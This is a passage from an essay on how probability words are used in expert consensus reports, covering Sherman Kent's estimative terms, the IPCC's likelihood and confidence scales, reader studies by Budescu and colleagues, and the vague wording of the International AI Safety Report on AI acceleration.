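# Probability Words and Understatement in Consensus Assessments of AI Acceleration

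## Probability words, consensus assessments and AI acceleration

The executive summary of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it is "plausible" that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The report assesses AI capabilities and risks for governments. A minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for a dramatic acceleration could not get a probability from that sentence. She might guess one in three, since it names three outcomes and ranks none of them, but an expert who put the chance of acceleration at 5% could have agreed with it, and so could one who put it at 70%.

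"Plausible" is used here as a verbal probability, a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is, such as "likely", "unlikely", "a small chance" or "almost certain". These words cause little trouble in conversation, where the exact figure isn't very important and the listener can ask for it. They cause more trouble in a consensus assessment, a report in which many experts agree on a joint statement of what is known, usually for governments. Dozens of authors have to accept the same word and thousands of readers may act on it, possibly without anyone noticing that they have different numbers in mind.

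### Kent and the "serious possibility"

The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent ran into this problem in 1951, while serving on the Board of National Estimates, which produced the US intelligence agencies' joint judgements for senior policymakers. He described it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), published in the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In March 1951 the board issued an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. After some hedging about the Kremlin's intentions, it concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from the same year, confirms Kent's wording and dates the conclusion to 20 March.

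This was a consensus text. The agencies had sent written contributions, about twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee of senior agency officials had revised and approved it.

A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" was meant to convey. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

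The second discovery bothered Kent more than the first. A better explanation can help a reader who misjudges a phrase, but here the authors had agreed on the wording without agreeing on the odds it stood for. Kent wondered whether the same was true of the board's earlier estimates. On 4 May 1951, probably after Kent had begun asking around, a follow-up estimate found that military preparations were continuing. It repeated the "serious possibility" wording with added emphasis but still gave no odds.

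Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers could not have inferred them from the words anyway. So they started again from the numbers and kept only five grades between certainty and impossibility. The right-hand column below is calculated from Kent's margins.

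| Phrase | Kent's central figure | Margin | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The chart is a bit rough. A probability of 15% falls in none of its five grades. The chart puts "probably not" at 30%, but in a note to readers Kent defined "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym, as a chance of about one in four. He also saw that a chart can't keep a correctly chosen word from misleading readers. If something important has a 30% chance of happening, "improbable" is correct by his chart, but it will give most readers a much more negative impression than the writer intends.

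Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they cannot estimate, and never to modify it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" hints at odds without stating them. Kent thought writers often used such phrases to avoid responsibility, because the phrases seem definite but nobody can later hold the author to them. "Plausible" in the sentence about AI progress works much like Kent's unmodified "possible", so it leaves open whether the writers could not estimate the odds or chose to omit them.

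Kent's colleagues mostly resisted. The opponents, whom he called "poets", held that a writer on uncertain matters can convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions give language a false precision. He conceded one strong point to them, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer encodes it. Wark reported a survey consistent with this in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the rest. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In a later introduction to his essay, the CIA noted that his efforts to quantify these judgements "did not prevail".

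### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, went further than the CIA. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out what it calls calibrated language, which is probability or confidence words whose meanings a body has fixed in advance. The note's likelihood scale assigns a range to each probability word, so that "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%.

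Forecasters use "calibrated" in a different sense. Their forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. People easily confuse the two properties, but either can hold without the other.

Suppose a panel defines "likely" as 66 to 100% on page one and always uses the word that way. It calls fifty events likely, and twenty happen. The panel's language is calibrated, and careful readers knew what it was claiming. But its forecasts are badly off, because at least 66% of the events should have happened and 40% did.

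Suppose a forecaster privately gives fifty events a 20% chance and fifty others an 80% chance. Ten of the first group and forty of the second happen, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But in her published report, she calls all hundred "a serious possibility". A reader who tracked the outcomes for years could learn that about half of her serious possibilities happen. He still could not tell the 20% events from the 80% events, which is the information he needed.

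So a fixed vocabulary conveys a judgement clearly but doesn't show whether the judgement is accurate. Checking accuracy takes many forecasts. The Soviet bloc did not invade Yugoslavia in 1951, but we can learn almost nothing from that about which board member had the better estimate, because the outcome would be unsurprising if the chance of invasion was 20% and not very surprising if it was 65%. The same will be true of a single forecast about AI in 2030.

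### Who writes the assessments

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. The Panel consists of representatives of its 195 current member governments. It does no research of its own. Instead, hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to assess the published literature, according to the IPCC (2024). Governments and observer organisations nominate these scientists, and a bureau that the governments elect selects from the nominees. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the bureau chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations (IPCC, 2024).

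IPCC reports go through several rounds of review. Any expert may register to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft, which comes with a draft Summary for Policymakers. Finally, governments send written comments on the last draft of that summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts.

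After this, governments meet with the authors present and agree on the text of the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a way to make statements clearer, and holds that the authors' participation keeps any changes consistent with the underlying science. Governments accept the longer chapters as a whole, without debating individual lines. Authors may then change the chapters only to correct minor editorial points or to match the approved summary, so wording that governments agree on for the summary can end up in the chapters.

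Reaching agreement among 195 governments is slow and sometimes stalls. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the IPCC's next set of reports should come out, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The news report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) describes one camp that wants the results before the UN climate talks of November 2028 and another, including India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China, that wants more time so that scientists from poorer countries can contribute. The IPCC's chair suspended the session. The secretariat asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December free to continue it online, Bomzan (2026) reported in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

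The *International AI Safety Report* is newer and much smaller. World leaders commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first edition was published in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of just over 30 people drafts the text. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

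Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior academic advisers, civil society organisations, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The published list includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States.

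Governments do not approve the AI report's text. Bengio and colleagues state that the nominees gave only technical feedback and that the writing team had full discretion over the content, adopting reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Bengio carries final responsibility, and a disclaimer adds that the report need not represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. An IPCC summary may contain a cautious phrase because a delegation would accept nothing stronger. No delegation had that power over the AI report, so if wording such as "plausible" is vaguer than the evidence requires, the cause must be the writers' own caution, the effort to satisfy a hundred-odd contributors who disagree, or the subject itself.

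### What AI acceleration means

AI acceleration is a marked rise in the rate of AI progress, in particular one caused by AI systems doing AI research. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could finish software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If that pace held for another 28 months, the time horizon would double four times, to 8 hours. This would be rapid progress but not acceleration, because the doubling time would stay the same. If the doubling time instead fell to three and a half months, progress would accelerate, and the time horizon would double eight times in the same period, to 128 hours, or about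 three working weeks.

The mechanism that most concerns forecasters is a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of designing and testing new AI systems. Their successors arrive sooner and do this work better, so each round is shorter than the last. Bengio and colleagues wrote that decades of progress could then happen in years. They also wrote that the loop might run slowly, because research goals are often ambiguous and testing whether a new training method helps can take a long time, even when the idea came quickly.

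Estimating the probability of AI acceleration is hard, partly because there are so few past cases to count. A weather forecaster who says 70% can look back on thousands of similar days. The OECD, which built the scenarios for AI progress that the report uses, offered one historical analogue, DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived. That case shows that such a speed-up can happen but not how often, and the sequencing machines did not do the research that improved them. Bengio and colleagues found "minimal empirical understanding" of the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI.

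There is also no agreed measure of AI acceleration. The executive summary of the AI report describes progress that accelerates dramatically but sets no threshold. A pilot study cited in the report asked whether, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record on past questions, gave 8%. The OECD's scenario "Progress accelerates" describes a level of ability, with systems in 2030 that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks. AI could reach that level through steady exponential growth with no change of pace, or it could speed up threefold for two years and still fall short. These are different events with different probabilities, so a minister who asks for "the probability of acceleration" has to choose one before anyone can answer her.

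Finally, AI advances faster than assessment reports are updated. The IPCC publishes its assessments every five to seven years. The AI report appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence from before December 2025. By October that evidence was ten months old, and if the time horizon had only kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown about 2.7-fold.

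## How the IPCC turns evidence into a defined probability word

An IPCC author has to judge the evidence for a finding before calling it "likely". The 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues gives the steps for all three IPCC working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and the ways to limit it. Until then the groups had described uncertainty in different ways. The steps apply to key findings, the conclusions that chapter authors may place at the front of their chapter and that can end up in the Summary for Policymakers.

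### From evidence to confidence

The IPCC first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust. The rating depends on the kind of evidence (theory, measurements, model results, expert judgement), its amount and quality, and whether it is consistent. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research lead to the same conclusion.

They also rate agreement across the scientific community, not just within the team, as low, medium or high. Consistent evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. Five small studies might find the same effect because they used the same faulty instrument, and specialists who know about the fault would reject the conclusion.

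The authors use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels.

If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a confidence level or a probability. If only one rating is at the top of its scale, they do so when they can and otherwise report the ratings, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". These rules cover six of the nine possible combinations. The three left out include medium evidence with medium agreement, which is surely common. The note's authors later advised teams to state confidence in these cases whenever possible.

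Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. We can have very high confidence that something has a small chance of happening, for example that a well-tested ten-sided die has a 10% chance of landing on seven. A low-confidence finding has weak support but may still be true. Authors are supposed to publish such findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they did. So when a summary doesn't mention a danger, a reader can't tell whether the authors thought it improbable or had too little evidence to assess it.

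Finally, the authors write what the note calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and the agreement behind the finding, how the team reconciled conflicting results, and what it assumed. A reader who knows the range that "likely" stands for in a summary can follow the word back to this passage to check whether the authors were right to choose it.

### The likelihood scale

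IPCC authors may state a probability if they can get one from statistical analysis, model results or a formal survey of experts. Where there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95%. Otherwise authors choose a term from the likelihood scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
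| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The asterisks mark three additional terms that the Fourth Assessment Report used in a few places and that later authors may use when appropriate.

Most of the ranges lie inside one another. "Very likely" covers 90 to 100%, which falls within the 66 to 100% range for "likely", so "likely" sets only a minimum probability. An author who calls a 97% finding "likely" is correct by the scale but withholds a good deal of information. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the language that "conveys the most information", and a reader who trusts them to do so can infer that a "likely" finding probably falls short of 90%. But this inference depends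 on the authors' habits, because a cautious team can call a "very likely" finding "likely" without violating the table's definitions.

Nesting also makes the forecasts hard to score. If a panel calls fifty events "likely" and all fifty happen, it may have been too cautious, or it may have meant 99% each time. The record fits the scale in both cases because "likely" includes 99%.

The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. If 65 of 100 model runs show a region getting drier, authors may still write "likely", because nobody can estimate such a probability to the nearest percentage point. The note does not specify how far below 66% an author may go.

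IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The phrase means a probability of 33–66%, which rules out both a 10% chance and a 90% chance. A team that cannot estimate the probability should instead report limited evidence and low agreement. Kent had reserved the unmodified word "possible" for similar cases.

### The intelligence agencies' scales

Kent's colleagues resisted his chart in the 1960s, but American intelligence agencies now have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for their analysis. British government analysts use a similar chart called the Probability Yardstick.

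| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

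These ranges have upper and lower limits, so "likely" excludes 95% in both countries. Readers therefore learn more from the word than IPCC readers do, if the analyst can tell a 70% chance from a 90% one. The American ranges meet at their edges, but the British ones have gaps between them, so a 77% judgement falls outside every range, as a 15% judgement did in Kent's chart.

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one, and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. A minister who reads reports from all three needs to know which scale each uses.

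The IPCC's open-ended ranges suit climate science better than they would suit intelligence analysis. Climate scientists often test whether an effect exceeds some threshold, and such a test supports the claim that something is "at least this probable". An intelligence analyst estimating the chance of an invasion usually has a single number in mind, with some room on either side.

### Choosing how precise to be

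The most practical part of the 2010 note is a list of six situations, lettered A to F, that range from almost no knowledge of a quantity to a complete probability distribution for it. Authors identify which one applies and report accordingly.

| | What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand or can measure the processes behind it only poorly | Evidence and agreement only, with no confidence level |
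| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, and how far they can rule out a change in the opposite direction |
| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, with the assumptions behind the estimate |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | A probability for an event or a set of outcomes | A likelihood term, which requires high or very high confidence |
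| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, which also require high or very high confidence |

In E and F the authors do not have to state the confidence level. When a likelihood term appears alone, an informed reader should therefore infer that the authors had high or very high confidence. Few readers will know this unless they have read the note.

The evidence can support more precise statements about some parts of a quantity's range than about others. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Fourth Assessment Report put it at "likely" between 2 and 4.5 °C and "very unlikely" below 1.5 °C. Values above 4.5 °C would be the most dangerous, but too little was known about them to quantify their probability. The report said only that substantially higher values could not be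 excluded.

Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report even improbable extremes, because these can matter a great deal if they are severe or irreversible. They also suggest rating a cause and its effect separately. A team might have low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse this century but high confidence that sea levels would rise by metres if it did. If the team merged these into one low-confidence finding, readers would not see its high confidence about the sea level rise.

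### One finding, step by step

One example is the Sixth Assessment Report's estimate of how much humans had warmed the planet's surface by 2010–2019, compared with 1850–1900. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) reconstructed how the IPCC got from published studies to the word "likely" for this estimate.

Three studies by different research groups gave ranges of 0.89–1.17 °C, 0.92–1.30 °C and 0.94–1.22 °C. Each was a 5–95% range, so it covered the middle 90%. The studies used different statistical methods and their ranges overlap between 0.94 and 1.17 °C, which supports high ratings for both evidence and agreement. With ratings like these, authors may state a probability, and they can leave out their confidence level if it is high.

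The IPCC then took the smallest interval, with endpoints in tenths of a degree, that contained all three ranges, and called it the "likely" range. The lowest endpoint of the three was 0.89 °C and the highest was 1.30 °C, so the likely range runs from 0.8 to 1.3 °C.

Each study's 90% range was narrower than this one, so the numbers alone would have justified "very likely". IPCC authors often choose a weaker term, as they did here, to allow for errors the studies could share, such as a fault in the climate models they all rely on. This is a reasonable precaution, but how much weaker the term should be is a matter of judgement. A reader of only the summary sees a probability of at least 66% and can't tell that the studies reported a higher one.

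The report's best-known sentence on the subject uses no probability word and states that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a fact without qualifiers when the evidence is overwhelming. Earlier reports rated a related claim, that humans had caused most of the warming since about 1950, as "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The move to "unequivocal" came partly from better evidence and partly from a change in the claim, since it is easier to be certain that humans have warmed the planet than by how much.

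*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in an academic book on the IPCC, describes how governments argued over the word "unequivocally". Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to it, and India's said that confidence differed between atmosphere, ocean and land. The report's authors replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The word stayed, but as a compromise the sentence named the three parts and dropped the broader term "climate system". Germany's delegate wanted stronger wording in another sentence, and asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface. The report's authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

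*Hablemos claro sobre cambio climático*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who had analysed the language of the Fifth Assessment Report, criticises the likelihood scale for having no category for what scientists know with complete certainty. The IPCC states such findings as plain fact, but readers who don't know this convention may not notice that a sentence without a qualifier expresses more certainty than one with a qualifier.

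Dethier found a deeper problem with the IPCC's use of "likely". At least one of the three warming studies used classical statistics and at least one used Bayesian statistics, and the IPCC combined their 90% ranges without comment, although the two kinds mean different things. A classical 90% range comes from a method that would produce ranges containing the true value about 90% of the time if researchers repeated the study many times. A Bayesian 90% range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and some starting assumptions.

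The difference can be large. Suppose researchers test 100 claims, 10 of them true, and accept any that pass at the 10% significance level. About 9 of the 90 false claims will pass. If 8 of the 10 true claims also pass, only 8 of the 17 accepted claims, or 47%, are true, although many people would describe the test as giving 90% certainty. The difference is much smaller for human-caused warming, because well-established physics made the claim credible before anyone ran the test. It could be large for a surprising claim in a young field.

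Dethier proposes reading an IPCC likelihood more modestly, as a score for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence according to the best method available. This describes what IPCC authors do quite accurately. But it gives policymakers less than the likelihood scale seems to offer, because it isn't obvious how to weigh costs and benefits with a score that might not be the probability of the event.

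### How IPCC authors use the scheme

Authors don't follow the note uniformly. In the summary of the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, 79% of the uncertainty terms were confidence levels and about 6% were likelihood terms. Confidence levels made up 94% of the terms in the summary of the 2019 report on land and 98.5% in the summary of the 2019 report on the oceans and ice. Authors relied on confidence levels partly because research on land use and adaptation produces fewer numbers than atmospheric physics does. Ratings of evidence and agreement, fairly common in the chapters, almost disappeared from the summaries, as did findings of low certainty.

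The land report also seems to use "likely" as an ordinary English word when it predicts that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary". The prediction has no analysis behind it that would yield a probability. Several 2019 report authors blamed deadlines for such lapses, and some teams added their uncertainty terms only after writing the text.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, tested whether IPCC authors share the note's definitions. In 2018 they sent an online survey to experts contributing to the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports. Of the 346 people who opened it, many skipped questions.

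In one task, people assigned confidence levels to seven combinations of evidence and agreement, with 210 to 247 responses for each. They gave higher confidence for better evidence and higher agreement, in line with the note. But when both were low, only 12% declined to assign a level, although under the note authors should report just the two ratings in that case.

In another task, the experts saw "likely" or "very unlikely" paired with high or medium confidence, sometimes alone and sometimes in sentences from IPCC reports. They gave a lower and an upper probability for each. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the note's range.

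| Phrase | Range in the note | Experts' answers inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

These people were writing the reports. For "very unlikely", the average answer was about 16 points wide, which is wider than the whole category.

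The results probably make the authors look a little worse than they are. Someone who answered 60–80% for "likely" counted as wrong, although the boundaries are fuzzy. Respondents were also working from memory or intuition, while an author writing a draft can look up the table. The people who finish a survey like this may not be typical, although it's hard to say which way that would push the figures. But fuzzy boundaries can't explain the fall from 50% to 18%, because the boundaries were the same in both cases and only the confidence level changed.

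Training or background may explain some of the variation. Among physical scientists, 81% reported following the note always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists responded, so the exact figure isn't reliable. Some respondents thought the scheme didn't fit their field at all. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" For such cases, the note recommends reporting evidence and agreement without a probability, but that helps little if summaries rarely carry those ratings.

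### What "likely, medium confidence" asserts

The experts had trouble with medium confidence because the note by Mastrandrea and colleagues defines the two scales separately and explains only briefly how they combine. In earlier interviews cited by Kause and colleagues, some authors treated the scales as interchangeable, so a team would write "very likely" if it had numbers and "very high confidence" if it didn't. Others thought a likelihood term describes a model's result and a confidence level describes how much to trust it.

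For example, the 2019 report on the oceans states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk since 1979 in every month of the year. On the first view, the authors are at least 90% sure that it has. On the second, their analysis of the data gives a probability of at least 90%, but they have not yet said how much they trust the analysis.

Adding confidence levels can also come close to a contradiction. The Fifth Assessment Report put climate sensitivity at "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" above 6 °C, with medium confidence. If there is at least a 66% chance that the value lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, there is at most a 34% chance that it lies outside that range, including above 6 °C. This limit should also carry high confidence, because it follows from the high-confidence finding. It is therefore unclear whether confidence about values above 6 °C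 is high or medium.

If the confidence ratings apply to the authors' knowledge of a temperature range, they conflict, because the same range has two ratings. If each rating applies to a statement about the range's probability, the authors have high confidence that the chance is below about a third and medium confidence that it is below a tenth, which is consistent.

Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed making the second answer official. The authors would collect every probability distribution for climate sensitivity that they take seriously. The best-supported distributions might give a chance of between 1 and 10% for more than 6 °C. A larger group would also include less well-supported distributions, some of which give a chance of 30%. The authors could then write "very unlikely (medium confidence)" based on the smaller group, or "unlikely (high confidence)" based on the larger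 one. They would gain confidence by giving up precision, without doing any new research. A planner might use the narrower range to site a car park and the wider one to site a nuclear power station.

Kause and colleagues contrast this proposal with their own finding that experts gave wider ranges when confidence was lower, but the two may be more compatible than that suggests. A respondent who read "likely (medium confidence)" may have given a range wide enough to trust, roughly as the proposal would have a careful reader do. But then "likely" no longer means 66–100% to that respondent, and a report's writers can't know how much each reader will widen the range.

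American intelligence analysts have a simpler rule. Directive 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

### Proposed repairs

A team that included people who wrote the 2010 note has proposed abolishing the confidence scale. IPCC authors would rate evidence and agreement together on five levels of scientific understanding, and would state a likelihood on its own wherever they could. Their findings would be easier to read, but some information would be lost. For example, the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5–4.5 °C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. The evidence behind that range grew enormously, and a likelihood alone couldn't show that growth.

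A more cautious proposal keeps the scales but specifies how they relate. Authors would tie each likelihood term to a particular dataset or model, use one only if they had high confidence in the method, and separately state their confidence in the finding itself. Each chapter team would also agree in advance on how to turn evidence and agreement into confidence, and would print its rule in the chapter. This would mostly help readers who check the chapters, while readers of the summary would still see two ratings for one finding.

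Kause and colleagues recommend training authors on the terms and printing the numerical range beside each word. Their results also give a reason to test any new scheme on authors before adopting it, since at least half of the answers did not match the ranges in the current one.

### From the first guidance to the Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC developed this scheme gradually. According to *Uncertainty*, only the physical science group used defined uncertainty language in the First Assessment Report, and the impacts group added confidence statements in the Second. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report, but the group on limiting climate change did not adopt it.

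The probability ranges in the IPCC's 2001 physical science volume did not overlap. "Likely" meant 66–90% and "very likely" meant 90–99%. The IPCC removed the upper limits for the Fourth Assessment Report in 2007, so a "likely" finding could have a probability of 95%, which the older definition excluded. The guidance for that report also attached odds to confidence levels and let each working group choose its own approach.

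In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that all three working groups rate evidence and agreement in the same way. Mastrandrea and colleagues adopted this in the new note and removed the odds from the confidence scale. The IPCC kept the note for the Sixth Assessment Report so that readers could compare its findings with those of the fifth.

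These changes complicate comparisons across decades. Time's *Scientists Are More Certain About the Effects of Climate Change Than Ever* (2021) includes a journalist's count showing that most of the defined phrases appeared more often in the 2021 summary than in the 2001 summary, even after adjusting for length. The article treats this as a sign of better science. Better science probably explains part of the increase, but the IPCC also redefined the scales and applied them more widely between the two reports, and a word count can't separate these causes.

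The Seventh Assessment Report is in preparation. Experts were due to review the first draft of its physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October 2026, according to the IPCC (2026). It is unclear whether its authors have new guidance on uncertainty or are still using the 2010 note.

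## What probabilities readers take from the words

The IPCC prints the probability range for "very likely" in a footnote to its summaries, but the sentences usually give only the words. Some readers will never look at the footnote, and others will forget it within a few pages. Psychologists have run several experiments on what probabilities people take from the words, most of them led by David Budescu of Fordham University. They repeatedly found regressive readings, meaning that people took a word to indicate a probability closer to 50% than the writer intended.

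### The 2009 experiment

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers were 18 to 71 years old, and 60% were students. After answering questions about their environmental attitudes, they read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report in random order. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one.

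For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to show the probability they thought the report's authors had intended. They also gave the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the authors' intentions. So the question was about what the authors meant, not about what the volunteers believed. The experiment had four conditions:

- **No guide (65 people).** The volunteers saw only the sentences, like a reader who doesn't know that the IPCC defines its words.
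- **Translation table (67 people).** The volunteers saw the IPCC's table of ranges and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button.
- **Wide ranges in the text.** The IPCC's full range appeared next to the word in every sentence.
- **Narrow ranges in the text.** A smaller range from within the IPCC's appeared next to the word. It was 5 points wide for "very likely" and "very unlikely" and 10 points wide for the other phrases.

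The two conditions with numbers in the text had 91 people between them.

Budescu and colleagues first checked the lowest and highest values each volunteer gave for a phrase, counting the answers as consistent with the guidelines only if both values fell inside the IPCC's range.

| Phrase | IPCC range | Consistent, no guide | Consistent, with table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
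| Likely | above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| More likely than not | above 50% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

For "very likely", two of the 65 people without the table gave ranges that fit it, compared with four of the 67 who had it. The table helped across all the phrases taken together, but most people who could consult it still gave ranges that didn't fit.

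This test is strict. A volunteer who thought "very likely" meant 85 to 95% failed it because the range extends below 90%, though that is a minor misunderstanding. About two thirds of the volunteers in both conditions gave a range for "very likely" that fell partly inside the IPCC's. More seriously, 32% of the volunteers without a guide and 27% of those with the table put their whole range below 90%, which excluded every probability the IPCC meant. For "very unlikely", about half the volunteers in each condition made the equivalent mistake and put their whole range above 10%.

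Many volunteers also put the phrases in the wrong order, for instance by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely". Volunteers averaged 1.8 such reversals each without a guide and 1.7 with the table. Readers who get only the numbers wrong can still tell which of two findings is more probable, but these volunteers couldn't always do that.

Numbers in the text helped more than the table did. Adding them reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who reversed the order of any phrases from 64% to 50%.

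| Phrase | No numbers in the text | Numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so adding "very" made no difference to the typical reader. The typical reading of "very likely" was 86%, which was only slightly too low. But Budescu and colleagues noted that a quarter of their volunteers put it below 70%, and found it hard to believe that any IPCC author had such a figure in mind.

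Volunteers who saw narrow ranges also gave narrower ones, typically 11 points wide for "very likely", compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's full range. So an author with a fairly precise estimate can convey that precision to readers by giving a narrow range.

The experiment had two weaknesses. The researchers assigned the first 79 volunteers only to the no-guide and table conditions and used all four conditions after that, so the comparison between formats wasn't fully random. They also altered four of the IPCC's sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One of these said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. A reader who misses one of the two negatives will answer 90% instead of 10%, which looks like a misreading of "very unlikely" but has a different cause. All three "unlikely" sentences were altered,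 so the results for "very likely" and "likely" are probably more trustworthy.

### Larger samples and more languages

The same three researchers followed up in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. They dropped the questions about lowest and highest values because a shorter questionnaire let them survey more people. Respondents again read the phrases as closer to 50% than the guidelines intended. When the numerical range followed the phrase in the sentence, they again distinguished the phrases better and gave answers closer to the guidelines than when they had the IPCC's separate table.

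The largest study, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. It collected 10,792 valid responses, according to the team's report to its funder, which is reproduced on the grant database Grantome. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and gave a best estimate, lower bound and upper bound for each. One randomly chosen group saw the sentences with the IPCC's table, and the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

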